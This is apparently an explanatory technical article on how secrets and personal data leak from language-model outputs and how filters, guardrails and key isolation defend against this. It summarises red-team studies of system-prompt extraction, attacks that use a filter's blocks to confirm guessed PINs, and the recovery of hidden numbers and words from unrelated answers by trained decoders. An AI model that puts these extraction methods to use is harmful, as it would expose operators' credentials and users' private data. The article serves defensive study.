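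| False-alarm rate | Card numbers caught | Card numbers missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 82 | 18 | 2,500 | 3.2% |
| 0.1% | 57 | 43 | 1,000 | 5.4% |

The stricter threshold avoids 1,500 false alarms but lets another 25 card numbers through. Users notice when a filter removes a harmless number from an answer, but an operator may never learn about a secret that the filter missed. This pushes operators towards thresholds that miss more secrets. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* warns that too many false positives make alerts harder to trust. GitHub's *Copilot secret scanning for generic passwords is generally available* (2024) explains that GitHub limited what its password detector would report at launch to reduce false positives.

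Better detectors make the choice easier. Rahman, Wahab and Sohan (2025), in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, found that further training of language models greatly reduced false positives on code from 818 repositories. GitHub has since added a language model to check alerts. Hsu and Berlin's own detector, a token classifier with 141 million parameters, found 97.6 per cent of the card numbers at the 0.1 per cent limit, but only about 1 in 11 of its alarms would be real at the rates in the table. The limit also applied to each kind of data separately, so a filter that checked for all 12 kinds would raise more false alarms.

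The recall figures also depend on what counts as personal data. Hsu and Berlin used a language model to relabel their test data under the same definitions of their own that they had used for training. Their detector found 90.9 per cent of driving licence numbers in one dataset under the new labels but 30.6 per cent under the original ones, largely because the original labels included many numbers that nothing in the text identified as licence numbers.

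### The same number can be public or private

Privacy Filter is meant to flag a phone number only if it belongs to a private person, who may want to keep it secret, and not if it belongs to a shop that wants people to find it. Some numbers fit both categories, such as one that a self-employed plumber uses for customers and friends. Hsu and Berlin's detector also flags organisations' numbers, so that each operator can decide what to do with them.

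People also often disagree about whether data is sensitive in a given context. In *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) labelled 200 documents, separating data that should always be hidden from data whose sensitivity depends on the context. The 85 people they asked to redact documents agreed with 89.4 per cent of the labels for data that should always be hidden, but only 47.7 per cent of the context-dependent ones. On the researchers' scale from 0 to 1, Privacy Filter scored 0.58, while the best language models, given software tools, averaged 0.71.

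Whether a filter should block a reply also depends on who will receive it. A customer who asks for their own delivery address should get it, but a stranger who asks for that address should not, even though the reply could be identical. A filter that has only the text cannot tell these cases apart, so the operator's software has to supply the user's identity and permissions.

### Filtering a reply as it appears

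Chat products usually stream replies, displaying the text while the model is still generating it, so a filter can act too late. If a filter recognises a card number only when all 16 digits are present, the user may already have seen the first 15. Stopping the reply then does not help, because the user can calculate the last digit from the others using the card number's checksum.

The safer method is to hold back the latest part of the reply until the filter has checked it. A pattern rule for card numbers needs a delay only about as long as a card number. Privacy Filter can need a much longer one, because each of its eight layers uses 128 later tokens, so the scores for one token can depend on text up to 1,024 tokens later. At 50 tokens a second, a delay of 128 tokens lasts about 2.6 seconds, and one of 1,024 tokens about 20 seconds.

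A shorter delay lowers recall when the clue comes after the value. In OpenAI's test, the filter found 57 per cent of phone numbers followed by a clue and 32 per cent of those without one. If the system releases a number before the clue arrives, recall is probably closer to the lower figure. Some systems could delete the number from the screen afterwards, but the user may already have read or copied it.

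### What commercial guardrails cover

Cloud companies sell these filters as part of services called guardrails. AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information* describes the one in Amazon Bedrock, its platform for running AI models. The filter covers names, postal and email addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers, financial account numbers, passwords, API keys and private keys. Customers can add their own categories, and for each category, built-in or custom, they choose whether to mask the string or block the whole response. AWS recommends masking for most personal data and blocking for credentials.

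AWS also advises operators to filter what an AI agent writes to its memory, its logs and other agents, since secrets can leak through any of these. It warns against masking so broadly that users work around the filter. According to AWS's *OpenAI privacy-filter for PII detection and masking is now available* (2026), customers have also been able to deploy Privacy Filter through Amazon SageMaker, another of its AI services, since July 2026.

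A service's list of categories does not show how well it detects them. Davis (2026), in *Your Sensitive Data Has Left the Chat*, reports that corporate data-protection products use some machine learning but still rely on regular expressions or keywords for most detection. So a service may list passwords among its categories and still miss "summer2024". Operators can check by planting canaries (fake sensitive strings) in typical replies and counting how many the service finds. An operator protecting its own password can instead have the filter search for that exact string.

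## Does a filter that already knows the secret hold?

An exact-match filter reliably stops a model from printing a listed secret verbatim, but not from disclosing it in another form. When the filter blocks an output, it can also confirm an attacker's guess. An attacker can find a PIN this way, but not a random 128-bit key, as long as the filter reacts only to the complete key.

The operator gives the filter a list of secret strings in advance, such as the database password in the support assistant's system prompt, so the filter does not have to recognize what looks like a password. It therefore catches a listed password like "summer2024", which scanners that test for randomness miss.

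How often the filter blocks harmless replies depends on the secret's entropy. A harmless reply will almost never contain a random 128-bit key. But if the secret is the PIN 1984, the filter blocks every reply that mentions that year.

### The best evidence for exact matching

Operators need a check outside the model, because most models guard secrets poorly. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) put a random 16-character code in the system prompts of 363 models and told each model never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, got the exact code out of 296 of them. A model counted as having leaked the code after one success, so the result does not show how often each model would fail. Like OWASP, the researchers recommend fixed checks outside the model.

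Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, compared such a check with other defences. Most of the team works for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, and the paper recommends the company's product. They targeted Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Google's safety filters turned off, set up as a bot whose system prompt contained an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code.

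A second copy of the model wrote ten attacks per round. For the next round, it reworked the five most successful attacks, studied the bot's replies and tried new approaches. A program gave each reply 0.30 for every secret it contained, 0.10 for the bot's name and 0.05 for each run of seven or more words from the system prompt. A defence counted as broken when a reply scored 0.9, the score for all three secrets.

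| Defence | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| Screening requests with patterns and a classifier | 39 |
| Secrecy rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Ranking the system prompt above the user's text | 247 |
| Secrecy rules at the start and end of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter that blocks parts of the system prompt | Not in 500 rounds |
| All of these together | Not in 500 rounds |

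The four defences that relied on the model to obey instructions broke between rounds 49 and 277. Short tests would have made them look much better. With secrecy rules at both ends of the prompt, no reply scored above 0.05 in a 25-round test, but the score had reached 0.95 by round 277. Scores typically stayed near zero for many rounds and then jumped within a single round.

Deep and colleagues then tested the output filter alone and with all the other defences, in three more runs of 500 rounds for each setup, and found no leaks. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000.

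When they removed the filter from the full set of defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks produced a leak. None scored above 0.10, and a single secret would have scored 0.30, so the leaks contained only the bot's name or fragments of its instructions. Together, the other defences had kept all three secrets from appearing literally, though each had failed alone. The comparison therefore shows that the filter stopped these smaller leaks, but not that the secrets would have leaked without it.

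### What the scoring could not detect

The filter and the scoring program both searched for literal text, so a reply that passed the filter was almost certain to count as safe. A reply that gave away a secret in an altered form would have scored zero. Since the system kept the highest-scoring attacks, an attack that drew out a disguised secret was no more likely to be kept than one that failed completely.

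Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs miss paraphrased, encoded and indirect disclosures, and they suggest adding a checker that judges meaning. They tried the filter with only one model and did not test multi-turn conversations. They also do not report testing how many harmless replies it would block.

People regularly get past such filters when a disguised secret counts as a success. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, studied an online game run by their employer, the security company Lakera, in which players try to get a password out of a model. Players win a level by typing in the correct password, however the model revealed it. At one level, a program blocks replies that contain the password and requests that use certain words. More than 15,000 people played the research version in late 2024. They had to beat this level to reach the last one, which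 added a longer system prompt and a second model that looked for disguised passwords. Depending on the version of the game, between 2.9 and 6.4 per cent of those who reached the last level beat it.

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest for researchers that gave defenders more freedom. Each team had to protect a six-character secret and could write a system prompt, a program that searched replies for the secret and edited them, and instructions for a second model that did the same. Of the 72 defences submitted, 44 left the model useful enough to qualify. Attackers broke all 44 at least once, including those of the three winning teams, whose filters also looked for altered forms of the secret.

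Only 4 per cent of the 137,063 attack chats succeeded, but an attacker needs just one success. The contest used two older models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. Newer models may refuse more of these requests, but they are also better at rewriting text in whatever form a user asks for.

For literal leaks, the evidence from Deep and colleagues is still strong, mainly because the filter is ordinary code that compares the reply with a list, so nothing an attacker writes can change how it checks a reply. The long run of zero leaks could not by itself rule out a rare failure, but it mostly confirms that the team built the filter correctly and applied it to every reply. The filter is valuable protection against accidents, since a model that prints a password by mistake will usually print it unaltered.

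A filter that already knows the secret does much less against a skilled attacker. Even replies on unrelated subjects can disclose a secret, as Bhardwaj and colleagues showed by recovering 24 of 50 PINs from lists of numbers after discarding every exact or near copy.

### How a block confirms a guess

An attacker can test a guessed password by asking the assistant to print it. The assistant prints a wrong guess, but the filter blocks the right one, and the block tells the attacker that the guess was correct. In the 2024 contest, some teams checked their answers this way without using up their limited number of scored guesses.

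*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) applies the same reasoning to filters that block training text, such as MemFree. If a system with such a filter prints a long enough string, that string cannot be in the training data. A string's absence from the output is weaker evidence that it is in the training data, because the model may have left it out only because other text was more likely. But if an attacker can make the model almost certain to write the string, its absence can be attributed to the filter, which gives the attacker a nearly perfect test of whether the string was in the training data.

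The researchers tried this on GitHub Copilot, using code added to a popular project on known dates. With its filter on, Copilot could produce all the code added after October 2021 but often could not produce earlier code. They concluded that its developers had last collected training data that month, which matched the date for other OpenAI models of the time.

They also showed that a filter can disclose secrets that the model was not trained on. They built a filter from every 20-token run in GPT-Neo's training data and added 1,000 private keys that were not in that data. They recovered about 90 per cent of the keys by observing which text the system could not produce, using roughly 340,000 queries on average. Training the model with differential privacy would not have prevented this, because the guarantee would have covered the weights but not the filter.

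The keys were far too long to guess whole. But the filter reacted to runs of 20 tokens, and the attacker already knew the standard text that comes before such a key, so the attacker could confirm the key one token at a time. For example, a 128-bit key written as 32 hexadecimal characters has $16^{32}$, or $2^{128}$, possible values, but an attacker who can confirm each character separately needs at most $16\times 32=512$ guesses.

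A filter that blocks only the complete key never confirms part of it, but an attacker can ask the model for the key in pieces. Blocking short pieces prevents that but lets the attacker confirm guesses at them one by one. A filter that blocks any 16 consecutive characters of the key is a reasonable compromise. Blind guessing is impractical because only 17 of the $2^{64}$ possible runs of that length occur in the key, but pieces of 15 characters still get through.

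### How many guesses a secret can withstand

Suppose that the filter reacts only to complete secrets, every candidate is equally likely, and the model will print whatever candidates the attacker supplies. If a reply contains a share $s$ of the remaining candidates, seeing whether the filter blocks it gives the attacker, on average,

$$h(s)=-s\log_2 s-(1-s)\log_2(1-s)\ \text{ bits}$$

Each reply gives the most information, one bit, when $s=1/2$. A guess at a single four-digit PIN gives only about 0.0015 bits. An attacker who tests one PIN per reply needs up to 10,000 replies, while one who puts half the remaining PINs in each reply needs at most 14, because $2^{14}$ is more than 10,000.

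No reply could hold half of the possible 128-bit keys. The table shows the maximum number of replies an attacker would need if each could contain one candidate or up to 1,000.

| Secret | Candidates | One candidate per reply | Up to 1,000 per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A season and one of 50 years | 200 | 200 | 8 |
| Four-digit PIN | 10,000 | 10,000 | 19 |
| Six random letters and digits | 57 billion | 57 billion | 57 million |
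| 128-bit key | $3.4\times10^{38}$ | $3.4\times10^{38}$ | $3.4\times10^{35}$ |

Exact matching therefore has a serious drawback for the weak passwords that classifier filters tend to miss. An attacker who suspects that the password is a season and a year can identify "summer2024" in eight replies by seeing which ones are blocked.

### A code that never appears

An operator can avoid visible blocks by having the system quietly generate another reply. But the secret may then be conspicuous by its absence. Suppose a model picks codes at random from a set of 100, each equally likely, and the system draws again whenever the secret code comes up. The attacker sees only the other 99 codes. After $n$ of these draws, the expected number of them that have not yet appeared is

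$$99\left(\frac{98}{99}\right)^{n}$$

After 455 draws, on average about one code other than the secret has yet to appear, so the attacker has about two codes left to consider. After 1,000 draws, that average is about 0.004, and the only code still missing is almost certainly the secret.

For a four-digit PIN, the attacker would need about 92,000 draws, or about 920 replies listing 100 numbers each, before only one number besides the PIN is missing on average. A 128-bit key would take about $3\times10^{40}$ draws. Real models do not choose numbers evenly, so a number may also be missing because the model rarely picks it. The attacker would then need more draws or a similar model for comparison.

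### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In November 2024, ChatGPT users found that it could not write the name David Mayer. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed this to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. The blocked names worked normally in OpenAI's service for developers, so the restriction was in the ChatGPT product, not the model's weights. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes ChatGPT stopping midway through an answer, erasing the text on the screen and showing an error message.

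The errors let users work out which names were on the list. By sharing results on social media, they soon found five more. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had been in prison. Another was Jonathan Turley, a law professor who had written about ChatGPT's false accusations against him. Ars Technica inferred that the other names were probably added after similar complaints. If so, the filter indirectly disclosed who had complained, which some of them might have preferred to keep private.

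Exact matching works poorly for personal names because many people may share one. Ars Technica gave the example of a teacher who could not get help sorting a class list because it included a pupil called David Mayer. It also pointed out that someone could put a blocked name on a web page to stop ChatGPT from processing the page. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and removed it from its list of blocked names. Turley (2024) wrote in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* that people who asked ChatGPT about him had received an error message for more than a year.

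### What it costs to hide the block

A system can hide that it has blocked a reply by answering as if it had never had the secret. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) does this to protect whole system prompts. It judges whether a reply depends on the system prompt from the probabilities the model gave to the reply's tokens. If the reply appears to, the model answers again using a dummy prompt of similar length that contains only general instructions.

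One demonstration used an email assistant whose secret instruction limited drafts to 100 words. An attacker told the assistant to state various word limits as its own. When the system withheld replies that appeared to leak the prompt, it blocked stated limits close to 100 words and let the others through, which revealed the real limit. With the dummy prompt, the assistant repeated every stated limit, right or wrong, so the attacker learned nothing from comparing the replies.

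Jiang and colleagues also attacked 79 real system prompts and scored how close in meaning the recovered text was to the original. For Llama 3.1 8B, deliberate attacks scored 91.0 out of 100 without protection and 73.1 with PromptKeeper, about the same as when the model had no system prompt (73.2). Attacks that used only ordinary questions scored 90.9 without protection, 85.0 with PromptKeeper and 83.0 with no system prompt, so a little information still leaked. These scores compare whole prompts and would hardly change if the recovered text included one correct PIN.

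This protection makes the assistant follow its instructions less closely, because some replies no longer use the real system prompt. It also requires the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide in full, and it works best when the system prompt is the same for every request. The researchers tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Regenerating a reply does not solve the problem of the missing code either. If the model without the secret picks the secret code once in 100 times, and the system replaces a reply whenever that code comes up, the code appears in only one reply in 10,000. To remove the gap, the operator would have to use the model without the secret for every request that does not need the secret, not only after a suspected leak.

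Another option is to refuse every request of a certain kind, whether or not the reply would contain the secret. This blocks far more harmless replies when the secret is a low-entropy string. The system would have to block all four-digit numbers, including years and prices, to hide which one is the PIN. It could protect a 128-bit key by blocking every string of 32 hexadecimal characters, which would inconvenience programmers but few other people.

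The model's own refusals would also have to follow a uniform rule. Deep and colleagues report that their attacker gained information by watching how refusals changed between requests, even when the model never printed the secret.

Rate limits restrict how much an attacker can learn. Pfister and colleagues used data from their game to estimate the effect of ending a session after three blocks. This would have stopped 75 per cent of the attacks that all their separate checks had missed, because many successful attackers had triggered blocks earlier in the session. It would also have cut off more legitimate users, especially those whose harmless requests looked like attacks.

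A limit on blocks alone still protects a PIN poorly. To identify the PIN, an attacker needs each candidate to produce a different pattern of blocked and delivered replies. With $n$ replies and at most three blocks, the number of possible patterns is

$$1+n+\binom{n}{2}+\binom{n}{3}$$

This first exceeds 10,000 at $n=40$. The limit therefore raises the number of replies a careful attacker needs from 14 to 40. Ending the session after a single block would raise that number to 9,999, but one false alarm would then shut out a legitimate user.

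An attacker can also start again with a new account. Comparing requests across accounts makes this harder, but it can reveal what other users have submitted. Debenedetti and colleagues (2023) tested an image classifier that rejected any picture resembling one that someone had already submitted. They could tell with perfect accuracy which of 2,000 images other users had sent by resubmitting pictures and watching for rejections.

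For passwords and PINs, the operator can instead change the secret whenever the filter blocks a reply, so that a guess confirmed by the block no longer works. This takes some work after every false alarm, and it doesn't protect a birth date or a home address, which the operator cannot change.

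## Can a secret leak through answers that never contain it?

Yes. A secret in a model's context slightly changes the probabilities of everything the model writes, even on unrelated subjects. An observer who collects enough answers can sometimes work out the secret from them. Researchers have recovered PINs and other short numbers this way from models that refused to reveal them. An output filter that searches for the secret cannot prevent this, because the answers do not contain it. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a long random key.

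### How a secret shifts unrelated answers

A model computes the probability of each new token from all the text in its context, and its design doesn't isolate any part of that text from the rest. Northeastern University's *Why and how AI chatbots are leaking our own information* gives an example from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. When the prompt described a man as a doctor and asked for his favourite song, the model answered "Stayin' Alive".

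A PIN usually has a much weaker effect, but weak evidence adds up. Suppose that an assistant has one of two PINs in its context, and that the PIN slightly affects whether the assistant calls a delivery "quick" or "fast". With PIN A it writes "quick" in 55 per cent of replies, and with PIN B in 45 per cent. A single "quick" favours A by only 55 to 45, or about 1.2 to 1. If the replies are independent, the observer can multiply these ratios, and each "fast" cancels one "quick". A typical run with PIN A then gives these odds:

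| Replies | "Quick" | "Fast" | Odds in favour of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 9 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 100 | 55 | 45 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 500 | 275 | 225 | 23,000 to 1 |

A real reply contains many tokens whose probabilities may shift, so an observer may need far fewer replies than this. But the observer must know how each candidate secret affects the model. They can calculate this directly if they have the model's weights, or otherwise put secrets of their own into the same model's context and study its replies.

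The number of replies needed depends on the secret's entropy and on how much each reply leaks. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, derive a lower limit. With $K$ equally likely secrets and $I$ bits leaked per reply, an attacker who accepts an error rate of $\varepsilon$ needs at least

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K-1}{I}$$

replies. For an error rate of 10 per cent and half a bit per reply, the minimum is 22 replies for a four-digit PIN and 229 for a 128-bit key. So if the leak rate stayed the same, the key would need only about ten times as many replies as the PIN, although it has vastly more possible values. The formula gives only a minimum, however. The attacker also has to turn the evidence into a key, and nobody can compare $2^{128}$ candidates one by one.

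### Recovering PINs from lists of random numbers

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested an attacker who has the weights. They put a PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model, told the model not to reveal it, and asked for lists of ten random even numbers. The attacker then inserts each candidate PIN into the same prompt and calculates how probable the model would have made the lists that it actually wrote. If $c(s)$ is the prompt with candidate $s$, and $y^{(i)}$ is the $i$th list, with $T_i$ tokens, the attacker chooses

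$$\hat s=\arg\max_s\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log P\!\left(y^{(i)}_t\mid c(s),\,y^{(i)}_{<t}\right)$$

Adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying the odds in the example, and dividing by $T_i$ gives every list equal weight.

Before scoring the lists, the researchers threw out any that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number that differed from it in one digit. Using about 20 of the remaining lists per PIN, the attack ranked the true PIN first among all 10,000 candidates for 24 of 50 PINs, in the top five for 36 and in the top ten for 42. A thief with five tries before a lockout would therefore guess 72 per cent of these PINs. In a trial run on 12 other PINs, the attack never ranked the right PIN first with three lists, but did so for half of them with 20.

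The attack worked much less well on other models, recovering one of six PINs from Phi-3.5 Mini and none of six from OLMo 2 7B. Scoring Qwen's lists with either of those models also gave worse results than scoring them with Qwen itself, so the traces differ from model to model. But an attacker may not always need an exact copy of the weights. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* reports success rates of up to 80 per cent against models that handle images and text, using harmless questions and a weaker substitute model.

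For a secret to leak this way, the answers also have to vary. When Bhardwaj and colleagues asked for numbers from 1 to 10, Qwen wrote nearly the same list whatever the PIN, and the attacker did no better than chance.

### Eight commercial models

Fairoze and colleagues tested the more common situation, in which the attacker sees only a commercial model's text output. They gave eight models random numbers to keep confidential and asked the models to do harmless tasks, such as filling a table with invented figures. They then trained small language models, which they call decoders, to predict each digit of the secret from the replies.

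With one-digit secrets, the decoders were always right for six of the eight models. With two digits, they recovered every secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four, they recovered 82 per cent from Opus and 44 per cent from Gemini, but their accuracy was near chance for GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast. With eight, their best result was on Gemini, where they got 41 per cent of individual digits right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

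These are best-case figures, because the researchers tried many tasks and several decoders and reported the most successful combination for each model. At two digits, the decoders had also seen every test secret during training. A real attacker could train on every secret too, since there are only 100 possible values. At four digits, only five of the 98 test secrets had appeared in training, so the decoders must have learned something more general than a description of each secret.

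The rate for Opus was highest when the attacker chose each request based on the digits already recovered, but the same approach lowered Gemini's rate from 44 to 23 per cent. Collecting the training data for the attack on Opus cost about $5,000 at list prices, but the attacker pays this only once and can then use the decoder against anyone who uses that model. The operator of the targeted assistant never sees the training requests, so the operator's rate limits cannot restrict them.

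Tasks that called for lists of numbers leaked the most, and open-ended writing leaked almost nothing to these decoders. In another experiment, the researchers hid a single digit in the context, gave six of the models real users' requests, and deleted every digit from the replies. A decoder that compared the meaning of sentences still identified the hidden digit 61 per cent of the time for Opus, and one that used the length of replies identified it 41 per cent of the time for GPT-5.4. Chance was 10 per cent. The experiment had only 80 test cases, but it shows that removing all numbers from a reply would not be a complete defence.

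Fairoze and colleagues also report that manipulation often extracted a social security number from two AI agents that would not disclose it when asked directly.

### Suppression, and why firmer instructions can backfire

A model that must keep a number secret may avoid writing it even where it would be harmless, such as in a list of random numbers. Fairoze and colleagues call this suppression. If $P(\text{secret})$ is the share of the $N$-digit numbers in the model's replies that match the secret, they define it as

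$$1-\frac{P(\text{secret})}{10^{-N}}$$

A two-digit secret would make up one in 100 of the two-digit numbers in a model's answers by chance. If it makes up only one in 1,000, it appears 90% less often than expected, a suppression of 0.9. An attacker can identify the secret from this shortfall, just as they could if a filter silently removed one code from a set.

Across the eight models, the ranking by suppression closely matched the ranking by leakage, with a correlation of 0.95. Most of this correlation comes from the difference between models that leak a lot and models that hardly leak. Among the three leaky models that the researchers compared separately, the correlation was 0.50, but three models are too few to establish a relationship.

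Better evidence comes from contexts that held several numbers of the same length. The decoders recovered the protected number far more often than chance from most of the models, but no more often than chance from the others. Recovery also depended on how prominent the secret was. When the researchers moved a two-digit secret from an explicit announcement to one line of a memory file and surrounded it with other numbers, recovery from Opus fell from 38 to 3 per cent, while recovery from Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed above 50 per cent.

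If suppression causes leakage, a firmer order to keep the secret could cause more of it. The researchers trained a decoder for each model on replies written under a standard secrecy instruction, then tested it on replies written under other instructions. The table shows the percentage of digits recovered from two-digit secrets.

| Model | One short sentence | Standard instruction | Long formal policy |
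|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 43 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 42 | 62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 70 | 68 |

The decoders for Opus and GPT-5.4 did better under the formal policy than under the instruction they had been trained on, so the policy probably did make the secret easier to read. The low figures for the short sentence are less reassuring, because Opus's 5 per cent is below the 10 per cent expected from guessing, and a decoder trained on replies to the short sentence might do better. Each figure is also based on only ten secrets.

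Bhardwaj and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen3 8B, where stricter instructions reduced the leak. From a single list of the model's numbers, the attacker had to identify which of four PINs the prompt contained, or that it contained none, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 79 per cent under the standard instruction, 60 per cent when the prompt told the model not to let the password affect its numbers, and 44 per cent when it warned of an audit for leaks. These instructions were meant to remove the secret's influence, while the formal policy mostly forbade disclosing or confirming it, which may explain part of the difference between the findings. The models and attacks also differed. Operators therefore cannot assume that a stricter instruction helps and have to test it on the model they use.

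### Secret words in stories

Words can leak as well as numbers. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then read two stories and chose the one whose writer had been given a particular word. No story contained its secret word, but the reader chose correctly 78 per cent of the time for Opus 4.6 and 79 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, compared with 50 per cent by chance. With up to 20 guesses and no list of candidates, the reader named Opus's word in 14 of 30 trials. One story by Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a stringed instrument of glowing wood and a character drawing a bow across it.

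GPT-5.4's score of 42 per cent is below chance, but it is also a sign of leakage, because a reader who is consistently wrong can improve by reversing the answers. When Holtzman and West told the models to avoid anything associated with the word, six of the seven fell below chance. Their stories avoided the word so thoroughly that the reader usually picked the other story. Under this instruction, Sonnet wrote about lighthouses for at least ten of the 15 secret words, but set its story in a hospital waiting room when the secret was "lighthouse".

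The stricter instruction did make the exact word much harder to name, cutting correct answers in the open guessing test from 45 of 210 trials to two. Without any secrecy instruction, the reader matched words to stories almost perfectly for Llama 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Sonnet. An ordinary instruction not to reveal the word reduced the reader's accuracy by 20 to 27 percentage points for those three models but made no difference for Opus.

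The reader could detect no leak from Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, which scored at chance, but the 70-billion version scored 84 per cent. Gemma 3 scored 59 per cent with 4 billion parameters and 83 to 84 per cent with 12 or 27 billion. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models make better use of the system prompt and write more varied stories. But a small model's replies may still hold traces that can be detected only by using the model's own probabilities, since Bhardwaj and colleagues recovered PINs from a model with 8 billion parameters.

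Short jokes leaked nothing about the secret word, whichever model wrote them. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words, so that joke could not reveal which of the 11 it had been given. Five-paragraph essays leaked information about the word only when Llama 4 wrote them, though they were nearly as long as the stories.

### Long keys, free text and other untested cases

Both studies of numbers gave the attacker a lot of help. The attacker knew that the secret was a number and how many digits it had, which matters because a decoder trained for four digits cannot recover a five-digit secret. Fairoze and colleagues say that the prompt must identify the protected value, because a general instruction to be discreet gives the model no specific number to avoid. The attacker must also know which model the operator uses and either have its weights or be able to send it thousands of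 requests. Fairoze and colleagues drew their secrets at random, whereas real PINs often follow patterns that could make recovery easier or harder.

Nobody in these studies tried to recover an API key or a long password. The results for eight-digit secrets suggest that leakage per character falls as the secret grows. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the decoders could identify the first of the eight digits every time, but that leaves ten million possibilities. If an attacker learned the first four hexadecimal characters of a 128-bit key, 112 bits would remain, far too many to search. Low-entropy strings are most at risk, as they are when a filter confirms guesses. Still, a decoder that recovered each character separately would not need to compare whole keys, and Kaneko and Baldwin's formula does not rule out such a decoder.

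The evidence on free text is also limited. A secret word in a story is much simpler than a confidential contract, and the reader usually had to choose between only two stories. In an experiment closer to real use, Fairoze and colleagues gave Opus a fictional user's memories, such as books read and health conditions, and tested whether a decoder could tell from routine writing which memories were in the context. The decoder detected 14 per cent of the memories present, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 2.4 per cent of absent ones. A language model that looked for memories stated in the text detected 8 per cent. The experiment used one user profile, and the decoder had to recognise known memories, not reconstruct unknown ones.

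### Noise on number tokens

Adding random noise to the model's scores can make a secret harder to recover. Bhardwaj and colleagues added noise to the scores of the 22 tokens that Qwen uses to write numbers. Without noise, the attack recovered four of six PINs. It recovered one when the noise had a standard deviation of 2, and none when the standard deviation was 4.

This does not establish that the noise worked. The runs without noise used 16-bit weights and the noisy runs used 8-bit weights, so the change in precision may have contributed to the result, and the test covered only six PINs. The noise is also independent for each token, so an attacker might partly average it out by collecting more replies.

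The researchers measured the effect on Wikipedia text using perplexity (lower is better). It rose from 8.30 to 8.80 at the lower noise level and to 10.27 at the higher one. Adding the same noise to every token's score raised it to 19.3 and 252, which would ruin the model's writing. Even when the rise is small, the damage is probably greater in replies that depend on numbers, because most words in an encyclopedia are not numbers. If a model gives the correct digit 19 times the probability of a wrong one, noise with a standard deviation of 2 would put the wrong digit ahead about 15 per cent of the time. A service could add noise only to lists of random numbers, but that would miss the traces Fairoze and colleagues found in replies without any digits.

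### Training answers not to depend on the secret

Fairoze and colleagues propose training a model so that its answers are about equally probable whatever the secret is. For a PIN, this would include writing the protected number as often as any other four-digit number when the task calls for random ones. The model would then sometimes emit the PIN without revealing that it is the secret. An exact-match filter would have to let these appearances through, because blocking them would again leave the PIN missing from the model's random numbers, which could reveal it.

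They have not tested the idea. Training on random numbers might remove suppression but still leave traces of the secret in the length or style of answers. For confidential text, a developer cannot list every possible secret that the answers should not depend on, and it is unknown whether training on many examples would carry over to new ones.

Complete independence may also be too strict a goal. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *GIF* that any token in the context may weakly affect any later token, so a rule that allowed no influence would block useful work. They instead estimate, in bits, how strongly a passage affects an answer by calculating how much small changes to the passage's numerical representation would alter the model's probabilities. An operator could then send only strongly affected answers for further checks. The method found nearly all the violations in the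 researchers' tests of prompt injection and privacy leaks, but they did not test it on attacks that recover a PIN from many replies. Such an attack can succeed even if every reply stays below the threshold for a check.

### Keeping the secret out of the context

Jiang and colleagues note that the only way to keep a system prompt perfectly private is to withhold it from the model. Withholding most system prompts would make them useless, but withholding passwords and keys is practical because an agent can use them without reading them. OWASP likewise says that operators should not treat the system prompt as a secret.

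In such a design, the model names the service it wants to contact, and a separate program adds the key to the request. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested such a system, made by their employer, Corvic AI, in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. Code run by the agent could make an authenticated request to GitHub, but the researchers found no key in the files and settings they searched or in requests to other sites. All 16 security checks passed. A connection to another service failed because the system put the key in the wrong part of the request, but this error disclosed nothing.

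Sixteen checks cannot rule out rarer faults. Hiding a key also does not limit what an agent can do with it. If the key allows the agent to delete files, an attacker who manipulates the agent may still be able to delete them. Operators also need to restrict each key's permissions and require approval for dangerous actions. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, systems for running agents still lack standard practices for protecting credentials.

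Keys can also enter the context by accident. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code for agents. Of the vulnerable skills, 80.5 per cent exposed information, because agent software copies a program's printed output into the model's context. A debugging message that shows a key therefore puts the key in the context.

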